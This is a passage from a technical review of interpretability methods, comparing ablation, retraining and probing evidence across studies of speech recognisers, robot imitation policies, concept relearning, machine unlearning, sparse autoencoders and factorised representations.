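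Hooker and colleagues point out two problems with retraining. The retrained network is not the one whose pixels they ranked, and accuracy may hold steady until every redundant copy of some information is gone. They therefore removed pixels in several steps and looked for sudden drops. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels can also be a cue, but still uses the test as an approximate benchmark. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, the gap is bird-shaped, and a new classifier can learn to recognise it. Holding an internal factor at one constant for all inputs leaves no such cue.

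### A speech recogniser trained with zeros

Moon and Brenner (2026), in *Does a Prosody-Trained Representation Help Beyond Trainable Fusion?*, ran both kinds of test on the same factor. They started from HuBERT, a network that turns speech into internal states, and kept its weights fixed. A separate encoder, trained to predict pitch, loudness and related properties of the voice, supplied 64 extra numbers for each moment of speech. Twelve small modules used these numbers to rescale and shift HuBERT's states before a recogniser turned them into text.

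They trained three versions of the system. *Baseline* had no modules. *Learned* had the modules and the voice input. *Null* had the same modules with the extra input set to zero throughout training and testing. They needed *Null* because the modules add about 1.2 million trainable weights and can adjust HuBERT's states even when their input is zero. On three collections of recordings, *Null* lowered the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words that come out wrong, by 0.71 to 1.45 points compared with *Baseline*. If they had compared *Learned* only with *Baseline*, they would have attributed that gain to the voice input.

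The first column of figures below compares the two separately trained systems. The others show how much the error rate of the trained *Learned* system rose when Moon and Brenner changed its voice input without retraining. All figures are in percentage points, and positive ones mean more errors:

| Recordings | *Learned* minus *Null* | Input shuffled in time | Input from another recording | Input set to zero |
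|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye (conversation) | +0.07 | +0.17 | +0.42 | +4.85 |
| Switchboard (telephone) | −0.09 | +0.30 | +1.06 | +16.93 |
| AMI (meetings) | 0.00 | +0.35 | +1.01 | +12.77 |

Zeroing the input to *Learned* raised its error rate on Switchboard from about 31 to 48 per cent. *Null*, which was trained with zeros as that input, has an error rate of about 31 per cent, so nearly all of the increase came from giving *Learned* a value that was absent from its training. Moon and Brenner therefore treat the zero condition only as a sanity check.

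Using the input from another recording is a better test, because it looks like an ordinary input. It made recognition significantly worse on all three collections, so *Learned* uses information about the particular recording. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because another recording supplies false information, as do the resampled values that Li and Janson studied. Shuffling the input in time harmed recognition less, and the effect on Buckeye was not significant.

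*Learned* therefore depends to some extent on its voice input, but *Null*, an otherwise identical system trained without that input, makes about as many errors. The confidence intervals allow for a benefit of at most about 0.3 points from the input. Moon and Brenner suggest that HuBERT's states may already contain much of the same information, so *Null* would get from HuBERT what *Learned* gets partly from the extra input. They did not test this.

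### A robot's latent variable

A well-known result in robot control seemed to show the reverse, that a factor can make no difference at run time but be vital during training. Action Chunking Transformers (ACT) learn to control a robot by imitating demonstrations. The network predicts the next 100 actions from camera images and joint positions. During training, an encoder also reads the demonstrator's actions and compresses them into 32 numbers, the latent z, which a decoder uses to reproduce those actions. z is meant to capture the demonstrator's style. When the robot acts by itself, there are no demonstrated actions to encode, so ACT sets z to zero.

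Zero-ablating the latent in a working robot changes nothing. The latent could still matter during training, for example by accounting for differences between demonstrations that would otherwise interfere with the decoder's learning. The original ACT paper tested this by training without the encoder. On two simulated tasks with human demonstrations, the average success rate fell from 35.3 to 2 per cent.

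Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated the experiment in the original code and did not find the drop. These are the average success rates on the two tasks, in per cent:

| Comparison | With encoder | Without encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 35.3 | 2.0 | +33.3 |
| First re-run, 10,000 steps, compressed images | 26.0 | 45.2 | −19.1 |
| Original images, 10,000 steps, 10 pairs of runs | | | +3.3 (−7.0 to +13.6) |
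| Original images, 100,000 steps, 3 pairs of runs | | | +3.9 (−3.7 to +11.5) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. In the settings Kang tried, these intervals exclude an effect of the published size but allow a moderate one in either direction. The cause of the published drop is still unknown, partly because the original paper does not state how long the networks in this ablation trained or how many runs it averaged.

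Kang's other checks show that the choice of checkpoint can reverse such a comparison. On one task, moving a cube from one gripper to the other, the version with the encoder was 4.4 points ahead at the end of training, after 100,000 steps. When Kang took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each of the same runs, the version with the encoder was 4.1 points behind. Its validation loss includes a penalty on the latent, so the same rule selects checkpoints by different standards in the two versions. An ablation with fixed weights avoids this problem because both measurements come from the same network.

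Kang therefore also tested the latent inside one trained decoder. The measure is the reduction in prediction error when the decoder receives the encoder's latent instead of zero:

z-advantage = (E_zero − E_sample) / E_zero.

The latent carried almost no information with ACT's usual penalty or with four weaker ones. The usual penalty adds 10 to the loss for every nat of information in the latent, while the whole prediction error was only about 0.09, so storing information there would raise the loss far more than better predictions could lower it. This does not explain the result for the weakest penalty, which adds only 0.001 per nat, and Kang does not determine the cause.

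A result near zero is informative only if the test can detect a latent that matters. Without any penalty, the latent reduced the error on the cube task by 84 per cent, which shows that the test can detect one. In another control, Kang replaced the encoder's output with random noise throughout training. The robot then succeeded 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent with the encoder and 74.2 per cent without it. Together, these results make it unlikely that the latent contributed much under ACT's usual settings, though they cover only simulated tasks.

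In one of Kang's variants, ablation and retraining suggest opposite conclusions about whether the network needs its latent. A coin flip decided whether the robot in the demonstrations handed the cube over high or low, and the first camera images did not reveal which. With a very weak penalty, the latent reduced the error in reproducing the early actions by 76 to 83 per cent, so setting it to zero would badly damage that readout. Yet the robots, which always act with a latent of zero, succeeded less often than robots trained without an encoder.

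*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) examines a language model that often produced what its training data had warned against. Setting four SAE latents linked to this behaviour to zero while the model ran had only a small effect, leaving the rate at 88 per cent. Fine-tuning the model with the same latents held at zero reduced the rate to 0. According to the paper, other pathways compensate at run time, and only training can change the association stored in the weights. But fine-tuning changes a model with or without the ablation, so these two figures cannot show that holding the latents at zero mattered. Testing that would require a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same data with the latents left alone.

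### Concepts that return after pruning

Retraining can also test whether a removed factor stays removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to label names in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

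In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the pruning lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. Before pruning, the neurons that responded most to place names were concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, more of the most responsive neurons were in the middle layers, and many of them had previously responded to related words. One neuron that used to respond to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

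The pruned model's quick recovery, to 0.915 in two passes, does not show that it had kept anything about places. The retraining used text in which the place names were labelled, so it taught the concept again, and the first fine-tuning had needed only three passes to reach 0.937.

The control also gives reason to doubt how important the pruned neurons were. In DistilGPT2, removing the top half lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, but removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Retraining after the targeted pruning raised the score to 0.507, well above its starting point, which suggests that the model had not finished learning the task before pruning. Lo and colleagues' experiment still establishes that a network can do without half of its neurons after retraining, even when it fails without them at first.

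A later experiment shows how much the result depends on which weights training may change. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used a tiny autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four hidden units, then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, lay in opposite directions. The researchers trained the network to stop reconstructing B while still reconstructing the others. They then tried to recover B by restoring a single number, the offset of B's output, to its earlier value.

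| During suppression, the encoder was | AUROC for B after restoring the offset | AUROC of a new linear probe on the hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.820 | 0.867 |
| Trained at the same rate as the decoder | 0.501 | 0.511 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. With the encoder fixed, training had only pushed B's score below the output's threshold, so one number was enough to restore most of it. When the encoder could change too, B's contribution to the hidden units almost vanished, though more flexible probes still detected traces of it.

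Samanta and colleagues also show that testing only inputs that contain B can falsely indicate a recovery. When they replaced B's suppressed score with its absolute value, B's output rose again, but it rose even more on inputs that contained A and not B. The AUROC was 0.159, far below chance.

### Classes that a network never learned

The strongest reason for caution about recoverability comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained network. The result is usually compared with a network retrained without that data. The retrained network was never trained on the category in question, so anything a probe recovers from it cannot be a remnant of the removed data.

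Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, trained image classifiers without some of the classes in their data. They then fitted a linear probe to each network's internal features, using labels for all the classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the probe recognised the missing classes 75.50 per cent of the time, compared with 4.61 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. The architecture alone does not explain the result, so training on the other classes must have built features that also separate the missing ones. Across many datasets and networks, the more accurate a network was on the classes it had learned, the better a probe could recognise the others.

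In one example, Cai and colleagues trained a network on three-dimensional shapes that included no pianos. When they gave it a piano and searched for the five shapes with the most similar features, all five were pianos. A network that has learned to tell many kinds of furniture apart can give pianos similar features without having a category for them.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared networks retrained without one class with networks that had learned it and then gone through an unlearning method. The class was aeroplanes, one of ten in the CIFAR-10 photographs. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned each network on just five aeroplane pictures and counted the passes needed to recognise 90 per cent of new ones. None of the networks in this table named any noticeable share of aeroplanes correctly beforehand:

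| Network | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 45.1% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0 of 3 | | |

The last four rows are unlearning methods. On the original network, which still recognised aeroplanes, the probe scored 98.2 per cent.

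The first row gives the baseline for this kind of evidence. These results do not show that a network kept anything about aeroplanes, even though a probe accuracy of 45 per cent is far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes, and most of the retrained networks could learn the class from five pictures. All the networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, so some of the useful features may come from those photographs rather than from the other nine classes.

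Compared with this baseline, SSD and POUR-D probably left some information about the class in their networks. Probes detected the class more easily in these networks than in the retrained ones, and these networks relearned it sooner while staying accurate on the other classes. For the other two methods, the probing and relearning results disagreed. SCRUB's features were no more readable than the baseline's, yet it reached 90 per cent accuracy on the class fastest. However, its accuracy on the other classes was then 0 per cent, so it had probably begun to classify almost everything as an aeroplane. Amnesiac had the most readable features in the table but never relearned the class within the time allowed.

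The same reasoning applies to a factor removed by ablation. If a new probe or a retrained network recovers the factor, the remaining state and the new training were enough to produce it. Recovery does not show that the network had kept a copy, because related features may be enough to rebuild the factor. Nor does it show that the network used the factor, since the retrained classifiers never named the missing classes. To argue that something was kept, a researcher has to show that recovery is easier than in a comparable network that never had the factor.

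### Old probes on a retrained network

A frozen probe is a poor way to follow a variable through retraining, because training can move the variable without weakening it. Suppose the shapes and colours network trains further and its middle layer slowly turns by an angle t, while the next layer turns its weights to match. The network's answers stay the same, so the loss gives training no reason to keep the old axes. A colour probe that reads only the second unit now receives

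score = sin t × shape + cos t × colour.

After a turn of 30 degrees, the score is 0.5 × shape + 0.87 × colour, and its sign still gives the right colour every time. After 60 degrees, it is 0.87 × shape + 0.5 × colour, so the sign follows the shape and the probe is right only half the time. A new probe trained after either turn would score 100 per cent. In this noise-free case, the old probe's accuracy does not decline gradually before it drops, although its margin shrinks steadily.

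Further training can make a variable harder or easier to read. The variable became harder to read in the coding model that *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed through reinforcement learning. In a different model, supervised fine-tuning raised probe accuracy on a similar task from 0.787 to 0.953, and the model's own failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials. The same paper cites work by Duan, who found that fine-tuning makes old probes unreliable but that storing the weights at lower precision does not. This fits the example of the turning layer, because the later layers can't adapt to a new arrangement when the weights are only rounded.

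Refitting the probe at each stage accounts for moving axes, but a refitted probe may still lose accuracy because training has weakened the variable itself. Samanta and colleagues found that this can happen even when nobody is trying to remove the variable. When they trained their autoencoder only on the 15 outputs other than B's, B's contribution to the hidden units could still shrink because it interfered with the features the network had to reconstruct.

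## From a necessary factor to a necessary factorisation

Even if properly controlled ablations show that a network fails without its colour factor, the network may not need its state to be divided into shape, colour and brightness. A network that mixed all three across every unit would also fail if a researcher removed part of the mixture. To find out whether the division matters, a researcher has to compare it with other ways of dividing the same state.

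### The same state on rotated axes

Let a and b be independent variables that each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and let a layer store them in separate units, h = (a, b). In the shapes and colours network, a is the shape and b is the colour. Turning the layer by 45 degrees gives the state

h_rot = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

Linear probes trained on each version are equally accurate. If R is the rotation and w is a probe's weight vector on the original states, the weights Rw give every rotated state the same score:

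(Rw)·(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = w·h,

because RᵀR is the identity. A ridge penalty doesn't favour either version, since a rotation keeps the length of w. The next layer can adapt in the same way, by changing its weights from W to WRᵀ. Refitting or retraining can therefore undo any rotation, so recoverability after a rotation cannot show which division is the right one.

Setting one coordinate to zero does distinguish the two layers. In the original layer, zeroing the first coordinate leaves (0, b), so a probe can recover b exactly but can only guess a. In the rotated layer, it leaves only (a − b)/√2. When a and b differ, a probe can recover both from this number. When they are equal, the number is zero and the probe has to guess. Each case occurs half the time, so the accuracy on either variable is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 per cent.

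| Layer | Coordinate set to zero | Accuracy on a | Accuracy on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 100% | 100% |
| Original | First | 50% | 100% |
| Rotated | None | 100% | 100% |
| Rotated | First | 75% | 75% |

Frozen and refitted linear probes give the same figures here. Both ablations lower the probe scores by 50 points in total, so the total damage is not evidence about the division. The matrix of ablations and probes provides that evidence by showing how the damage spreads across the variables. Removing both coordinates would not test the division either, because that ablation depends only on the space the two axes span.

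Projecting out the rotated layer's shape or colour direction would still restore the pattern of 50 and 100 per cent. The test covers only one proposed division, here the division into units, so it can't rule out a better one.

Accuracy is also a blunt measure of rotation. Suppose the layer turns by an angle t below 45 degrees. After the first coordinate is zeroed, the frozen probe for b receives the score

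b cos² t − a sin t cos t,

which always has the same sign as b. Without noise, the two accuracies therefore stay at exactly 50 and 100 per cent until t reaches 45 degrees. At 30 degrees, the smallest margin of the probe for b has already fallen from 1 to 0.32. The coordinate that remains then takes four different values, one for each combination of a and b, so a nonlinear probe could read both variables perfectly. A clean matrix of accuracies is compatible with a fair amount of mixing, and margins or nonlinear refits are needed to detect it.

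### What might need the division

"The factorisation is necessary" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| This readout needs the division | The same kind of readout does worse when retrained on rotated states | It does equally well |
| This network needs the division | With fixed weights, removing each factor harms its own behaviour and spares the rest, more cleanly than removing the parts of other divisions | Another division is equally clean |
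| Any network that solves the task needs the division | A proof, or repeated failure of networks that training keeps from forming it | One network that solves the task without it |

The derivation above refutes the claim about the readout for any linear probe that is allowed to use every coordinate. A probe frozen before the rotation would fail on the rotated states, but only because the rotation changed the format of its input.

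To test the claim about the network, the researcher has to measure the network's own behaviour, because a probe at the same site ignores the later layers. The researcher also needs to compare the factorisation with other divisions. Rotating the axes within the space that the factors span keeps the total information fixed and changes only the division. Matched random directions are a second control. A rival division, such as the latents of a second SAE, shows whether another sensible set of parts would also have passed.

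A rival factorisation found by an optimiser needs its own checks. *Parasite Features* (2026) works out conditions under which a search over rotations can find features that pass a causal test through a spurious pathway. For example, intervening on a direction found by Makelov and colleagues switched on a dormant unit.

The claim about all networks is much harder to establish. Training a network without one factor doesn't settle it, because the network may rebuild the same division in other units.

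### Whether a network's own axes are special

If a network treated all directions alike, its units would be an arbitrary choice of axes. Most activation functions break this symmetry because they act on each unit separately. A ReLU, for example, replaces negative entries with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, we get about (1.4, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

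*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measured how closely states line up with different sets of axes. The states lined up with the axes that the activation function singles out, and the standard axes had no special role of their own.

Language models are less clear-cut, because their residual stream passes states along mainly by addition. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied a rotation control to 12 language models. They matched each unit in one model to the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly on a set of sentences, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after rotating one of the models at random. If units were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

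The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The drop of 0.021 is small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs of models. Random rotation also lowered the scores when units were matched to recordings of human brain activity, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. A rotation that de Varda and colleagues optimised for the comparison did better than the models' own axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical".

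These results are correlations between models, without ablation. They show that single units are slightly better candidates for factors than random directions, but they don't show whether a model's behaviour depends on that advantage.

### Readouts that may use only a few coordinates

A readout can need the division if it cannot use every coordinate. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) studied image encoders whose training determines the representation only up to a rotation. If the true variables are z, the encoder learns Qz for some unknown rotation Q. Their method then looks for a rotation that undoes Q.

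Linear probes cannot guide this search because they work equally well after every rotation. The method instead estimates how each observed feature of the image responds to each coordinate, and looks for coordinates that affect few features. If a changes one set of pixels and b changes another, then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 each change both sets, so mixing a and b increases the number of features each coordinate affects.

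In the main tests with learned encoders, eight independent factors controlled each image. Zheng and colleagues compared the same encoder before and after their rotation:

| Measure | Coloured parts: before | After | Moving objects: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear readout from all coordinates | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| R² of a readout from one coordinate | −0.081 | 0.882 | −0.143 | 0.899 |
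| Correlation of coordinates with true factors, matched one to one | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.591 | 0.961 |

The single-coordinate readout uses a few labelled examples to choose the coordinate that best tracks a factor and to fit a scale and an offset. Before the rotation its R² was negative, meaning that it did worse than always predicting the factor's average. The encoder held the same information before and after the rotation.

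The division also helped a simple controller. In a simulated block-pushing task, the controller learned from 64 recorded steps and could use only two inputs to predict each coordinate. Its error fell from 1.45 to 1.10 after the rotation. Two inputs are nearly enough with the true variables because each depends on only a few others, whereas in a rotated state every coordinate depends on all of them.

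This is good evidence that these restricted readouts need the division. But the researchers imposed the restriction, and without it the readouts don't need the division. The experiments rotate whole representations and remove no factor, so they don't show that any network's later layers are restricted in a similar way.

They also show that the right division can be hard to find. Methods that use only the distribution of states, such as principal component analysis (PCA), left the variables about as mixed as before. The true variables were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and rotating such a distribution doesn't change it. The variables a and b would have been easier to separate, because their rotated coordinates take the values −1.4, 0 and 1.4, which reveal the rotation. Even Zheng and colleagues' method can't separate two variables that affect exactly the same features,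 and recovers only the plane that contains them.

### Five hidden processes behind one stream of tokens

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which division a network learns when its data consist of separate parts. The data came from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols and the other two each produced one of four. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The transformer received only the token numbers, and nothing marked them as combinations.

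To predict the next token well, a network has to keep track of what the tokens so far reveal about the hidden processes. It could do so in two ways. Take someone who is unsure about both the shape and the colour of an object. A joint representation stores a probability for each of the four combinations, which takes three numbers because the four add up to one. A factored representation stores only the probability of "square" and the probability of "red". It loses nothing as long as

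P(red square) = P(red) × P(square).

Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional hidden state, and what a network knows about it varies in two dimensions. The joint representation therefore needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and the factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. Shai and colleagues trained networks in three regimes:

| Data | Does the factored form lose information? | Learned representation |
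|---|---|---|
| Five independent processes | No | Factored, with 11 dimensions for 95% of the variance |
| A chain in which each process depends on the symbols of earlier ones | No | Factored |
| Independent processes, with some tokens replaced at random | Yes | About ten dimensions early in training, and more later if the noise is strong |

Random replacement links the processes because the network can't identify which tokens are genuine. A token is informative about all five processes if it is genuine and about none if it was replaced, so beliefs about the five are no longer independent.

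In the first regime, the untrained network needed about 100 dimensions for 95 per cent of the variance, and the joint form would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 dimensions, but networks with 480 gave similar results, which suggests that lack of room doesn't explain why the main network didn't learn the joint form.

Shai and colleagues found the subspace for each process by varying that process's symbols while holding those of the other four processes fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while all the data together had 12. These numbers would be equal if the subspaces were completely separate, so the subspaces overlapped slightly.

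The main experiments fit regressions to the states and measure variance and overlap, without removing any factor. The count of dimensions is only limited evidence for the division, because an invertible linear map could mix all five processes and still leave ten dimensions. The evidence for five nearly perpendicular planes comes from the overlap measurements. These show how the network arranges its information, but not whether later layers use each plane separately or whether the remaining 5 per cent of the variance matters.

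An ablation could test this. When the five processes are independent, the correct probability of a token is the product of five symbol probabilities, one for each process. Replacing the state's position in one plane with its average should therefore push the predictions for that process towards its base rates without changing those for the other four. Ablating random planes within the same ten dimensions would be the control.

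The theory already rules out the claim about all networks, because a joint representation never loses information and a network that used one could predict equally well. The noisy runs also count against the claim, since networks trained with strong noise moved to higher-dimensional representations when that improved their predictions. The results are evidence that training tends to produce the factored form, at least in small networks on synthetic data. In the noisy runs, this evidence comes mainly from counting dimensions.

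### New combinations of familiar parts

The strongest argument that a task can require a factorisation comes from generalisation. A system that has seen green circles, green squares and red squares should also recognise a red circle. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such generalisation requires each state to be a sum of one vector per concept, with changes in different concepts perpendicular to each other.

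A small example shows why the angle matters. The green circle is at (0, 0), the green square is at (1, 0), and changing the colour to red adds (0.6, 0.8), so the red circle is at (0.6, 0.8) and the red square is at (1.6, 0.8). A researcher trains a linear classifier for shape on every object except the red circle. The boundary with the largest margin is the vertical line x = 0.5, so the classifier misclassifies the red circle as a square. If the change to red had added (0, 1), at a right angle to the change in shape, the red circle would be at (0, 1) and the classifier would classify it correctly.

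The proof covers concepts with two values, a fixed encoder, and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, which tends towards the largest margin. It has two strong requirements, that a classifier work on all combinations after training on any permitted subset, and that classifiers trained on different subsets assign every input exactly the same probabilities. With two concepts, each permitted subset contains three of the four combinations. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for this setting, that sums with perpendicular directions are enough for this kind of generalisation.

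The theorem applies to every representation that meets the demands, and no ablation could establish a claim that general. It doesn't cover every network that solves the task, because it constrains only the layer that the linear classifier reads, not earlier ones. The proof also relies on success with every permitted subset, so a network that generalises well after one training run need not satisfy the theorem's conclusion. Perpendicular directions stay perpendicular after a rotation, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one concept per unit.

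Real vision models meet the condition only partly. Uselis and colleagues found that a sum of concept vectors explained the variance in the models' representations with an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for random baselines. The directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. Models with a higher R² also did better on unseen combinations when probes were trained on a tenth of all combinations. This is only a correlation across models, because they did not break the additive structure of one model to test whether its generalisation suffered.

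Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations*, show that separating the factors at one layer does not always help a network generalise to new combinations of them. Their networks received x and y coordinates through separate input units and had to draw a bright spot at that position. The training positions covered a square except for a region in the middle. Every x and y value in that region also occurred in training, so only the combinations were new.

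The networks failed in the missing region, often drawing several spots at once. They seemed to overlay memorised pictures that shared the requested x or y. By the measures used, layers encoded x and y less separately deeper in the network. A matrix of same-site probes and ablations at the input would show x and y as completely separate, since each has its own units, but it would not show that later layers mix them.

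Two changes fixed the problem. One added a penalty that pushed the first layer towards simple patterns in the picture's own two dimensions. The other added training pictures of single stripes, each showing only an x or only a y. For pictures N pixels wide, a stripes-only set needs 2N examples, while the data needed with spots alone grew roughly as N³.

Liang and colleagues' result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a linear classifier that reads the factors directly. Their decoder has many nonlinear layers between the factors and the picture. An ablation study therefore needs both evidence for a factorisation at one layer and evidence about what later layers do with it.

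### Dictionaries that divide the same states differently

All of this assumes the researcher has a definite set of factors to test. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the set depends on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three shapes and three colours. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each shape and each colour, and use two for any object. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", and use only one for any object. Training encourages SAEs to use few latents at a time, which favours the combinations in the larger SAE.

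Both dictionaries can reproduce the same states exactly, but ablating their latents gives different results. Ablating "blue" in the small SAE removes the colour of every blue object and leaves its shape. The large SAE has no latent for blue alone, and ablating its three blue combinations removes both colour and shape. A researcher using the small SAE would report that shape and colour are separate factors, while a researcher using the large one would report that the network can't lose either without losing the other.

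Something similar happens in real models. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of an SAE for GPT-2, to test whether the first SAE's latents were themselves combinations. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The second SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the first one's directions, so combinations account for only part of them. Larger SAEs also contained latents with no counterpart in smaller ones.

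Even SAEs of the same size differ when training starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of them. The shared proportion seems to fall as SAEs get larger. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two training runs shared 91.8 per cent of their latents when the SAEs had 512, but only 54.5 per cent when they had 32,768.

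*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers an explanation that returns to the rotation problem. Latents that rarely reappear in a second run still tend to lie in subspaces that do reappear, as if the runs used different axes for the same subspace. If so, a claim about the subspace is easier to defend than a claim about any single latent in it. Repeating the ablation with an SAE from a second run is an easy way to test this.

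Random dictionaries provide a harsher control. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some of their parts fixed at random values, or nearly so. On language models, these did almost as well as ordinary SAEs:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
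| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The causal editing score comes from RAVEL, the SAEBench test that involves editing facts about cities. Partly random latents do equally well on this test, so success on it cannot show that an SAE has found the network's own factorisation.

One of the "random" baselines left a lot of room for learning, because each latent's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

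Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic test in which the true directions were known. They built states from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct states fairly well using mostly wrong directions.

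### Factors that are not single directions

Another assumption is that each factor is one direction. In Shai and colleagues' networks, the natural factor is a plane, and no pair of axes within it is more natural than any other.

Removing a single direction from a plane can give a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a network arranges twelve hues evenly around a circle, with the first at (1, 0). Zeroing the first coordinate leaves only the second, which is unique for the top and bottom hues but shared within five pairs by the other ten. An ideal probe can then identify the hue only 7 times in 12, or 58 per cent of the time. If the circle were rotated by 15 degrees, all twelve hues would fall into pairs and the figure would be 50 per cent. If it were rotated by 7 degrees, every hue would have a different second coordinate, and an ideal probe without noise would make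 no errors. Only removing the whole plane gives a result that doesn't depend on the axes.

### Variables that occur together

Testing factors one at a time also assumes that the variables can come apart. Suppose a and b are now equal in 80 per cent of inputs, which is a correlation of 0.6. PCA, which looks for uncorrelated directions of decreasing variance, would then choose (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. A method that insists on uncorrelated parts thus picks exactly the axes that mix the two variables. Removing different parts gives these accuracies:

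| Part removed | Probes | Accuracy on a | Accuracy on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Frozen | 50% | 100% |
| a | Refitted | 80% | 100% |
| (a + b)/√2 | Refitted | 60% | 60% |
| (a − b)/√2 | Refitted | 90% | 90% |

After the removal of a, the refitted probe guesses a from b, much as a new colour probe could use brightness.

SAEs can mix correlated variables as well. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on states built from two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one. When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20 per cent of the first's appearances, the latent's direction included about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. This mixing reduced the SAE's average error, so the training caused it.

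Removing such a latent disturbs both features. Its direction is about (0.97, 0.24). Suppose its value is the state's projection onto that direction. If only the first feature is present, the state is (1, 0), and ablating the latent leaves (0.06, −0.24). The second feature, which was absent, now has a negative value that the later layers may never have received in training.

Chanin and colleagues looked for this in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, continuing training, and measuring how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but at 65,536 it still exceeded that of a random control. In a wider SAE, however, a latent for a general concept may stay inactive on special cases that have their own latents, so removing a latent for American cities might not affect New York.

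Testing on inputs where the variables are independent corrects for the probes' reliance on the correlation, but it can't separate variables that the network learned to represent together. If a and b were equal in every training example, nothing in training required the network to distinguish them, and its state may contain a single factor for both.
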